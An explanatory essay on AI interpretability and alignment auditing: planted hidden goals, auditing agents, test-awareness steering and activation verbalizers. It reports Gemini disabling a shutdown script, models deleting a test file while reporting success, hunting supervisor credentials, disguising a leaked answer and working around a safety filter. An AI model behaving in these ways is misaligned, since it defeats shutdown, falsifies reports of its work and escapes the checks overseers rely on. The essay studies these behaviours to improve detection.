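In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda said he no longer saw a way to understand AI systems deeply and reliably in time. That December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the interpretability team no longer aimed for complete reverse engineering, and called on other researchers to make a similar change.

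The team gave several technical reasons. Dictionaries still left a significant part of the activations unexplained, with no sign that this error would go away. Larger dictionaries kept revealing new concepts in what smaller ones had missed, so the error was not just interference between known features. Features also seemed to be spread over several layers. Self-repair, which Wang and colleagues had seen when they switched off heads in GPT-2, kept researchers from getting clean ablation results. Newer models that reason at length, use tools and act over many steps were also much harder to trace than a model that predicts a single word. Networks designed to be legible had made some progress, but the team saw no sign that they would become cheap enough for the most capable models.

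In a footnote, the team said it had come to think that some of a network's structure is legible and explains the main reasons for its behaviour. It also described a long tail of messy rules of thumb that affect the network's performance, on which researchers have made little progress. The team was willing to use methods that ignore this tail or only limit its effects, even if that left its understanding permanently incomplete.

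The team proposed instead to begin with a problem whose solution would help make advanced AI safe, then find a "proxy task", a measurable version of the problem that researchers can attempt on today's models. It recommended trying the simplest methods first, including ones that do not look inside the model. The team thought it had learned little in its first months of work on SAEs because it had measured progress by reconstruction error and sparsity. A perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but nobody knew how useful a slightly smaller error was.

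The team's example of this approach is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving maths problems on a computer, and its instructions warned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the researchers asked it to allow the shutdown. They read its written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about which mattered more, finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown mattered more, it always complied, and they ended the investigation.

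Changing the prompt was an important check because a model's written reasoning can mislead, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own addition did. However, researchers at Palisade, another organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification. The team could not look inside those models to see why.

Google DeepMind acknowledged that a proxy can diverge from the real problem. A lie detector might get a perfect score by catching only models that write "I should lie now", yet miss strategic deception. The team did not want ambitious research to stop. It described reverse engineering as one bet among several, said it could not rule out success with more time, and acknowledged that its members disagreed about how much undirected research the field needs. It still considered SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody had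 thought to look for. Researchers had used them to find, for example, that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place.

### Defences of ambition

Other researchers kept more ambitious aims. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. As of October 2026, none of the studies above shows that anyone has met this goal. Checking whether someone had met it would be hard, because it would require a list of the problems a model can have and a detection rate for each. DeepMind's dense probe detected one property of the user's request almost perfectly, but the researchers had thousands of labelled examples of that property, and nobody has a similar collection for a model's unknown goals.

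Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 dictionary, replied more directly a few days after the DeepMind post. His *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defended the aim of fully understanding neural networks. He argued that knowing the mechanism helps most when several explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they might with a scheming model. He compared gaining this knowledge to a programmer switching from printing a few values at a time to using a proper debugger. He also argued that future systems will differ from today's, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

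Gao's first argument is essentially Yudkowsky's argument about the traffic controller. It gives a good reason to want to understand the mechanism, but it does not show that researchers can. As evidence that they can, Gao pointed to progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits.

In a comment on the Google DeepMind post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo was sceptical of choosing research by its expected impact. He thought it nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. The team had partly conceded this in the post, but said that researchers already like curiosity-driven work and probably do too much of it.

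Critics made a different objection in 2026. They argued that the pragmatic approach judges research on a model's internals against methods that take less work, such as prompting. Projects then survive only if they improve a score, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works, and people may eventually treat a better score as the only kind of progress.

The DeepMind post has a partial answer, because researchers can test understanding with proxy tasks, such as predicting what an intervention will do or discovering a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model. They can score these tasks because the answers are known, but they can't score a search for something nobody knows is there. Reconstruction error doesn't solve this problem, because rare directions hardly affect it. An auditor couldn't use either measure to establish that nothing else drives the system.

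### What the results support

Three claims in this debate are easy to confuse: that SAEs do worse than simpler methods, that full understanding is out of reach, and that safety does not require full understanding.

There is good evidence that SAEs do worse at detecting concepts people can already name and illustrate. This evidence is narrower than the number of studies suggests. DeepMind, Kantamneni and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all relied mainly on the same collection of SAEs for the same family of fairly small models, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests on a Llama model from Meta. The gap in steering depends heavily on the quality of the labels. None of these comparisons tests whether SAEs can reveal something unexpected, because researchers can only build a labelled dataset for a concept they have thought of.

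The same experiments provide very little evidence about whether full understanding is out of reach. Afterward, Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even a perfect dictionary would let an SAE probe beat a dense one on unfamiliar prompts. The team's list of obstacles, especially the persistent error and self-repair, is better evidence. These obstacles are good reasons to doubt that present methods will give a complete account of a leading model within a few years, but they do not show that no method could.

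Whether safety requires full understanding depends on what "safety" means. The shutdown investigation shows that researchers can sometimes explain worrying behaviour without decoding any of the network. Anthropic's researchers also made a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 more informative by suppressing the model's awareness that it was being tested, although they understood little of its internal workings. These results support the view that partial understanding can reduce risk.

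They do not support the stronger view that partial understanding can replace verification. The planners of designed AI wanted to know that a system's goals were safe before they relied on it. In the discussion under the DeepMind post, one defender of the pragmatic approach wrote that it could well prevent a catastrophe, but would not necessarily let anyone know in advance that the problem was solved. A second, unwanted influence on behaviour could also go unnoticed in the long tail of messy rules that the team was prepared to leave unexplained.

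## Audits of models with a planted hidden goal

Researchers plant a goal in a model and ask colleagues to find it, because they can't score a search for a goal that may not exist. They call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. In an auditing game, one group trains such a model and other groups investigate it without knowing what is wrong with it. This is the most direct experimental test of whether people can discover a trained network's goal.

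### The first game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden goal was to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the same kind of goal that Lindsey and colleagues studied with attribution graphs. Someone who notices that such a model recommends chocolate for soup still has to work out the goal behind that habit.

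The trainers planted the goal partly through synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents. They also trained the model to conceal its goal when people tried to make it confess. Four teams then investigated the model blind, and three found the goal.

SAEs have helped auditors find hidden goals. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that teams identified the goal by inspecting which SAE features were active, although SAEs were only one of several techniques in the game. Google DeepMind also lists extracting a hidden goal among the proven uses of SAEs.

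Marks and colleagues also introduced a method that needs no access to the model's internals. They had the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's, because they thought that training a model to conceal its goal mostly affects how it behaves as the assistant. The model may therefore reveal more when it writes as someone else.

Three of the four teams succeeded, but that does not show that any team needed the model's internals. The teams could combine techniques, and nobody can repeat an audit once they know the hidden goal. Anthropic later noted that auditors also differ in skill, and that recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful results is nearly impossible.

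### Replaying the game with AI agents

Researchers can have an AI agent repeat the same investigation from scratch as often as they like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an investigator agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, it won the same game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%.

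Anthropic found that interpretability tools and training-data search were key to winning the game. In one run, the agent used the tools to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by asking the model. This is the best evidence that internal access mattered in this game, but it concerns agents, and a skilled person might have won without that access. Anthropic also warned that the success rates may be unrepresentative because it developed and tested the agent on the same game.

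The training-data search would probably be less useful on a real model. When someone plants a goal with invented documents, a search can find those documents in the training data. If a goal arises by accident, the training data may not contain a document that describes it.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

One game can't show whether a tool works in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the tests.

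The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to disclose the behaviour. The milder training used examples of answers that kept it secret, and the stronger training also penalised answers that disclosed it.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, which makes 896 attempts per set. At the end of an attempt it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if a judge who knew the answer accepted any one of them. These are some of the average success rates:

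| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| User messages for the model to write, set up by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced openings for the model's answers, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

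The three best tools all work from outside the model. They relied heavily on the helper, which tried many different prompts at once, because the agent rarely used the same techniques well on its own.

The five tools that used internals helped mainly on the easiest models, those with document training and the milder concealment training, where they raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered its success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

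Averages can hide a tool's success on a particular model. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when someone mentioned specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. With an SAE it succeeded in 8, because features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about policy. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two outside methods, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

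Sometimes a tool surfaced the evidence but the agent missed its significance. For the model that cheats on programming problems, the SAE surfaced features for the format of competitive programming questions, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A better investigator might recognize such evidence. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then wasted time on false leads.

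This benchmark relies on a judge to recognise the right answer among ten guesses, but an auditor of a real model would have nobody to say which guess, if any, was correct.

### When asking is enough

If a model will reveal its secret to anyone who asks in the right way, testing it can't show whether its internals contain useful information. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark around this problem. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used up to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain the rule truthfully, others to give a false explanation, and others to give none.

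An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the rest. The researchers proved a limit on how much any tool can add:

A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

A is the best accuracy achievable with the information in brackets. D is the ten examples, V is the model's explanation and W is the tool's output. The term I measures how much W reveals about the model's decision Y on a new case X, beyond what D, V and X already reveal. If the explanation reveals the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can raise A.

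When the model's explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, the best internal methods improved accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points. These methods use gradients, which measure how much a small change to each input would change the decision. SAEs, circuit tracing and the logit lens (which converts the activations of a middle layer into next-word predictions) gave no reliable benefit.

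Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues suggest this is because those tools mostly detected details in the input, such as a car's colour, whether or not they affected the decision. Linear probes had a similar weakness in the Stanford steering experiments.

Outside methods have an even larger advantage in studies of secret-keeping. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed coded instructions, and the third answered as though it knew the user's gender. The most effective attack forced the model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret is". Attacks of this type let a small auditing model find the coded instructions and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, but worked much less well on the secret word.

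SAEs and the logit lens also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without recalling the secret, so its activations at that moment often contain no trace of it. An auditor who examines activations therefore has to do so while the model is using the secret.

Methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs don't always work, though. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025) studied models that deliberately underperform on tests, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that these methods were not enough to identify them. A model that can keep a secret whatever the prompt would be the strongest case for internal access, but the benchmarks contain few such models.

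### How planting a goal makes it easier to find

All of these experiments assume that a planted behaviour resembles one that arises in ordinary training, and there are good reasons to doubt this. A planted behaviour usually comes from a short period of training on a single subject at the end, and the audit's designers know that it exists. A goal that emerges by accident could develop gradually throughout training and be spread across many parts of the network. It could also be only partly formed, so that the model pursues it only in some situations.

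Narrow training can change a model's activations even on text unrelated to that training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined this effect in 33 model organisms built from seven models. The method compares a model's activations on ordinary text before and after a flaw was planted. Szablewski and colleagues explain that amplifying the average difference is often enough to make the model reveal the flaw.

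Cywiński and colleagues saw this effect in an earlier draft, for which they had trained the secret-word and gender models without unrelated conversations. The internal methods were unrealistically effective on the secret-word model. They fixed this by adding ten times as many unrelated examples as secret ones.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They gave models with about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk using seven training methods, which they adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied greatly across training methods.

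The most realistic method of planting a quirk added it to the data for one stage of a model's original training. An investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk about 41% of the time on average across the trained models, but only about 11% of the time for models trained this way. The rate was 16% for "students", fresh models that learned the quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it.

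The best results also required a reference model, a version of the same model without the quirk. An auditor can subtract one model's activations from the other's and examine the difference. If a goal developed throughout training, there may be no version without it.

Methods that don't look inside a model may also benefit from planting, because they can get the model to reproduce what was planted. In AuditBench, having models continue raw text worked best on those trained on documents, succeeding more than 80% of the time, perhaps because it prompted them to write something like those documents. When the model that flatters Anthropic employees wrote user messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed its hidden behavior.

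In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that planting a flaw can damage the model in a way that hides the flaw from the tools used to find it. They retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a gentler method. The original versions had kept only 86% of the underlying model's score for conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the underlying model's. Failures on model organisms are therefore not conclusive, although Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues argue roughly that they are, because methods that struggle in such a favourable setting are unlikely to solve the harder real problem.

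The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities improved most with retraining. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some of the poor results came from models with impaired general abilities. The link was clear mainly for the logit lens, so it is not a defense of internal methods in general. Together, the two studies show that a success rate on planted flaws can overstate or understate how well a method works.

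### Tests on behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tried to avoid planting anything in the model. Their system searched ordinary transcripts for unexpected behaviour, then changed the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. In one case, a model made a programming error because a function's inputs had misleading names.

The researchers then gave a Claude Opus 4.8 agent a transcript and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. They knew the answer because they had already run the changed prompt. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read activations: an activation oracle, a similar method called a natural-language autoencoder, or an SAE. The researchers chose these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games.

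Agents given any of the tools predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predicting agents. The tools sometimes found the right clue, but in other cases they misled the agent. Their output usually described the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the agent could already see, but almost never identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour.

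This is the most direct evidence that success on planted flaws may not carry over to real ones, though most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices in stories. Karvonen and colleagues point out that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer internal representation. A real goal, if a model had one, might therefore be easier to read than the cause of a single programming error. They still do not find the result encouraging for behaviour that is harder to check, and they recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

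Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that, although planting a behaviour makes it possible to measure how much an audit catches, artificial behaviours may not resemble those in real models. Sheshadri and colleagues say that their models may be easier to audit than ones in which a bad behaviour emerged more diffusely. They advise testing every tool on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which kind a future system will resemble. This is sensible, but it would not show that a future system falls within the range tested.

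In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and Bricken (2026) describe an Anthropic trial in which a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. They conclude only that Anthropic's audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was *overtly* trying to sabotage the company, because the saboteurs had no training in concealment. Two harmless models are also too few to establish how often the audit raises false alarms.

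### Which demands an audit meets

A team that wins the reward-model game has met demand 2, reading the content of the goal, at least well enough for the judges. Many successes in AuditBench do not meet this demand because they identify only a behaviour. A model that "always flatters the user", for example, might do so to please people, to gain their trust, or out of a habit with no further aim.

The audit may also meet demand 1, finding where the goal is represented, depending on how the auditors discovered the goal. If they used features, they have a candidate for that representation, such as the feature for reward-model biases that Lindsey and colleagues found. An agent that gets the answer by making the model continue a document learns nothing about where the goal is represented.

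Demand 3 is to show that the goal drives behaviour on all relevant inputs, and no audit described here attempts this. Auditors usually confirm a suspicion with a few more prompts. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) helps somewhat, since its method can identify a hidden behaviour even when nobody knows which situations trigger it. However, the method requires examples of the unwanted behaviour in advance, and its rates of false alarms and missed cases are unknown.

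The games do not test demand 4 (that nothing else drives behaviour) because the search ends when somebody finds what the trainers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had, so an agent could report a real problem and still lose the game. They knew which behaviour they had added to each model but had no list of everything else that influenced the model.

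## Reading the internal states of deployed models

A company about to release a model has a harder search than the teams in an auditing game, because nobody has planted a goal in the model and so there is no known answer to check the findings against. Anthropic has nevertheless begun to publish what its researchers see inside its commercial models. It does so in system cards, which are developers' accounts of how they tested a new model and what they found. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, was Anthropic's first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability.

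### When a model recognises the test

Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, which give a model opportunities to misbehave. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes a series of emails designed to trick the model into blackmail. The emails activated features that represented something artificial about the scenario. If a model has recognised a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

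Anthropic's researchers therefore tried to suppress the recognition with steering vectors. Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the Alignment Forum, explains that they took some directions from an SAE and built others from contrasting prompts, which told the model that what followed was a fictional scenario or a real one. For the contrasting prompts, the vector v is a difference in means between the "test" prompts and matched "real" ones. What the two sets share, such as their grammar and subject, mostly cancels out, and v points from "real" towards "test". While the model works, a program replaces each activation h with

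h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength. With its recognition of tests suppressed in this way, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested much less often and showed misaligned behaviour at a rate of roughly 8%. According to Transformer, it was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

The 8% shows that the 0% was unreliable, but the 8% isn't the model's true rate either, because the formula shifts every activation by the same amount. Suppose the activation along v is 3 for an obvious test and 1 for a barely noticed one. Subtracting 2 leaves the obvious test at 1, so the model still partly recognises it as a test, and moves the other to −1, past neutral and towards "this is certainly real". Nobody knows which shift best imitates ordinary use.

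This is a good example of partial understanding. The researchers knew that certain directions tracked the concept of a test and that subtracting them changed behaviour. They did not need to know how Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests, which later computations used that recognition, or whether they had missed other directions that represented it. They used the model's internals to fix a test of its behaviour, and they did not find a goal.

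Anthropic later repeated the experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026 but released only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes three vectors, which contrast recognising a test with not recognising it, being monitored with not being monitored, and behaving differently when observed with behaving the same. The researchers subtracted the vectors at a tenth of the length of a typical middle-layer activation, roughly the most they could subtract before the model's output began to degenerate.

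Disturbing a network in any direction might make it behave worse, so they also built control vectors in the same way from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving and one about it leaving. These vectors had smaller effects or no statistically significant effects.

Subtracting the three awareness vectors made misaligned behaviour moderately more common, though still rarer than in two earlier Claude models without steering. Help with harmful requests increased the most. Deception hardly changed, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. This pattern may have arisen because a direction for "this is a test" overlaps with one for general suspicion. If so, the steering may have made the model more trusting of users as well as less aware of being tested.

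### Turning an activation into a sentence

A steering vector can only test for a concept someone has already thought of. Some newer tools are meant to describe an activation in ordinary language, whatever it contains.

Activation oracles, one of the tools in AuditBench, answer questions about another model's activations. Their standard training combines conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the words that came before or after the activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested them on tasks very unlike their training. For one task, the researchers fine-tuned a model to play Taboo by leading the user to the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle revealed both the model's goal and the secret word. The researchers also found that more varied training data consistently improved the oracles.

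It is hard to know how an oracle got its answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and answers from that. If the text mentions leaves, bark and shade, anyone could guess "tree". The answer would be correct, but an auditor could have got it by reading the conversation. Text inversion would be more dangerous with a deceptive model, because an oracle that reconstructs innocent text would give an innocent explanation.

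*Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes several partial remedies, including better training conversations, text that the model under study wrote, and activations from several layers and positions at once. According to the paper, larger gains will probably come from a better version of the training task that needs no labels.

A natural language autoencoder needs no labels at all. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the method has two parts, both language models. The activation verbalizer, V, receives an activation h and writes a description. The activation reconstructor, R, sees only that description and tries to rebuild the activation:

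ĥ = R(V(h))

The score rises as ĥ gets closer to h, and reinforcement learning trains both parts together to raise it. The arrangement resembles an SAE, but uses a passage of text instead of a list of dictionary entries. The descriptions are uninformative and the reconstructions poor at first, but both improve with training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports quantitative evaluations in which the descriptions became more informative.

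A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activation, but not that the description is true. If the verbalizer wrote "a tense courtroom scene" whenever a certain unrelated state occurred, the reconstructor could learn to map the phrase to that state, and the pair would score well even though the description was false.

The score also does little to reward the verbalizer for mentioning faint parts of an activation. Suppose a goal accounts for 1% of an activation's squared length. A description that omitted the goal but captured everything else perfectly would give a reconstruction with a cosine similarity of √0.99, or about 0.995. SAEs have the same weakness with rare features.

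Anthropic warns in the Mythos Preview card that its verbalizer may invent details, such as specifics of the context. If the verbalizer keeps mentioning a concept, especially at several tokens, the company treats this as solid evidence that the activations represent it. Repetition protects against random mistakes but much less against a consistent bias, which the verbalizer could have because it is a retrained version of Mythos Preview. When it describes a melodramatic conversation as a safety test, it could be adding that judgment itself rather than reading it from the activations.

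Another reason for caution is that neither tool helped agents in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, where nobody had planted the behaviour.

### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a second language model. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses only the model's own weights and calculus to produce a ranked list of words. The list can be misleading, but it can't contain a persuasive made-up story.

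The method starts from the fact that a small change to an activation in a middle layer alters the final activations at that token and every later one. For one prompt, a table called a Jacobian records how much each number at the end changes for a tiny change in each number at the middle layer. The researchers average these tables over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t, for all t′ ≥ t

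Here h_t is the activation at token t in the chosen layer, and h_final,t′ is the final activation at the same token or a later one. To read a particular activation h, they calculate

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where W is the model's own table for converting final activations into word scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The older logit lens leaves J out, which works only if every layer represents things in the same coordinates. The J-lens corrects for the changes between layers and can therefore read earlier ones.

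The average is meant to identify what the model is ready to say in general, rather than an activation's effect in one context. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. But the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". On other prompts, the lens indicated that the model had detected a bug in some code or a malicious instruction in search results.

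Each word in the vocabulary corresponds to one direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the "J-space" as the set of activations formed by adding nonnegative multiples of a small number, k, of these directions. They acknowledge that the choice of k is somewhat arbitrary. Because there are more words than dimensions, the same activation can also have several decompositions, which is a problem for SAE dictionaries too.

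The researchers then tested whether the model uses these directions. They can measure how strongly an activation extends along two word directions and swap the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If the output changes to match, later computations must have been using those words. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Global workspace*, gives the example of "France". Once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

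Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole. The model still wrote fluently, recalled simple facts and used correct grammar, but it did poorly on more complex reasoning. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available for deliberate thought. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed the words "fake" or "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that was otherwise absent. This supports the earlier steering experiments, which used a different method. In two models with planted flaws, the lens also showed words that hinted at the flaws, such as "secretly" and "trick" in one that wrote malicious code. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example of the method on an open model, so people outside Anthropic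 can at least check how the method works.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. Its output is noise in roughly the first third of the network. In its basic form it finds only single-token concepts, so it may be able to find "reward" but not "gain the user's trust until monitoring ends".

Averaging could also hide some directions from the lens. If a direction pushes the model towards a word in half of all contexts and away from it in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it matters in every context. The lens would detect a goal that operates only after a rare trigger if the goal used the same directions as ordinary words, but it might use different ones. Most of the model's processing also lies outside the J-space, so an empty reading would not show that no goal was active.

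### Inside Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic applied several of these tools to early versions of Mythos Preview. During training, a program regularly sampled transcripts and measured SAE features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. It flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activation reached the top 1% of a comparison set. Another program removed cases in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, cases like those Templeton and colleagues had found with Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for treachery. People then reviewed the most worrying of the remaining transcripts.

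The monitoring found real misbehaviour. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the computer for the criteria that would decide its score, and eventually found them. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as it considered emptying them. Anthropic sometimes fixed the training problems that the monitoring uncovered, but it never trained the model directly on the feature readings.

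Knowing that a feature is active is not enough to tell whether it makes misbehaviour more or less likely. In one session, the model lacked the credentials to finish a task and searched for them in the memory of the program supervising it. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active at the time. When the researchers subtracted that feature, the model kept to ordinary methods. When they strengthened it, the model also stopped searching for credentials, but because it refused the task as unsafe. In some other cases, a moderate increase made misbehaviour more common, and only a large one led to refusals.

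The researchers also built vectors from stories about characters who felt various emotions, then used them to steer the model when it was about to do something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. Peaceful and relaxed vectors made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often, so trying to make it safer by keeping it calm would have made it more dangerous. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, caution and perfectionism had the opposite effect.

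Different tools could also give different accounts of the same action. In one session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed with the filter, then planned to leave a gap where the user could add the setting later. SAE features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote the plan, although the text mentioned none of these. But the verbalizer's output described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic suggests that the model represented getting round a check but did not represent this as wrong. This interpretation is plausible, but it was chosen to fit both readings, and an auditor with only one of the tools could have reached a different verdict on the model's intentions.

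Anthropic also had to choose which tool to trust when the model deleted a test file it was not supposed to modify and then reported success. The model's written reasoning never mentioned grading, but the verbalizer's descriptions of about 10% of the tokens did, including a worry about being penalised for the deletion. No SAE feature for graders was active. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. This may be right, because SAEs miss many concepts. But the model's instructions described how it would earn its reward, so the verbalizer might have produced text about grading by reconstructing those instructions. Anthropic did not test whether the hidden reasoning affected what the model did.

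In one of the two cover-ups the researchers examined, the worst evidence was in the model's own writing. The model had accidentally seen the answer to a problem in a database and submitted it. It widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion, and wrote that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The internal evidence mainly helped show whether the model had found the answer by accident. No worrying feature was active when it ran the search that exposed the answer, which suggests that it had. Anthropic did not see such cover-ups in the final version of the model.

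The researchers were less successful at explaining where bad behaviour came from. Cheating on tasks and taking excessive liberties became more common late in training, but the effect of a given feature often changed over that period, so they could not attribute the increase to particular features. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data worked better, because it found examples in which very similar behaviour had been rewarded.

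### How often the model suspected a test

Anthropic also used the verbalizer to estimate how often Mythos Preview recognised simulated audits as tests without saying so. The researchers first removed conversations that openly referred to evaluation. They then had the verbalizer describe the activation just before each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its upcoming answer. A language model judged whether each description mentioned a test.

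About 83% of turns showed no sign of recognition, and 9.4% were ambiguous. The remaining 7.6% showed it in some form, usually without the model mentioning it in its text. In one audit, a customer asked a credit union's assistant to add a beneficiary to their accounts, and small hints suggested that they might be suicidal. The model offered help as though the customer were real, while the verbalizer's output described the conversation as an AI safety test.

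For comparison, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from its own staff's coding sessions, and only seven produced such a description, so the verbalizer evidently doesn't label conversations as tests indiscriminately. But coding sessions rarely involve a suicidal customer, and Anthropic acknowledges that false readings could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes. A large set of real crisis conversations would be a fairer control, but these are hard to obtain, and people would have good reasons not to share them.

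As a second check, the researchers built a linear probe for test recognition. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. They became more confident about a few transcripts that both methods clearly flagged, but the 7.6% figure is based on the verbalizer and the written text.

### What the safety verdicts rest on

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had trained, by essentially all available measures. It judged the overall risk from misalignment to be very low, though higher than for previous models. It also warned that its methods could easily be inadequate for much more advanced systems.

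That verdict rests mainly on behaviour. Anthropic describes its primary evidence as staff reports, automated monitoring of transcripts, tests for cheating and simulated audits. It used the internal analyses to explain incidents, find some new ones during training, and check whether models had distorted the audits by recognising that they were being tested. Anthropic could probably have ranked its models the same way without the internal analyses, but it would have had less reason to trust its tests.

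Behaviour also prompted the next change in the risk assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low because of greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at low and referred readers to a longer argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August.

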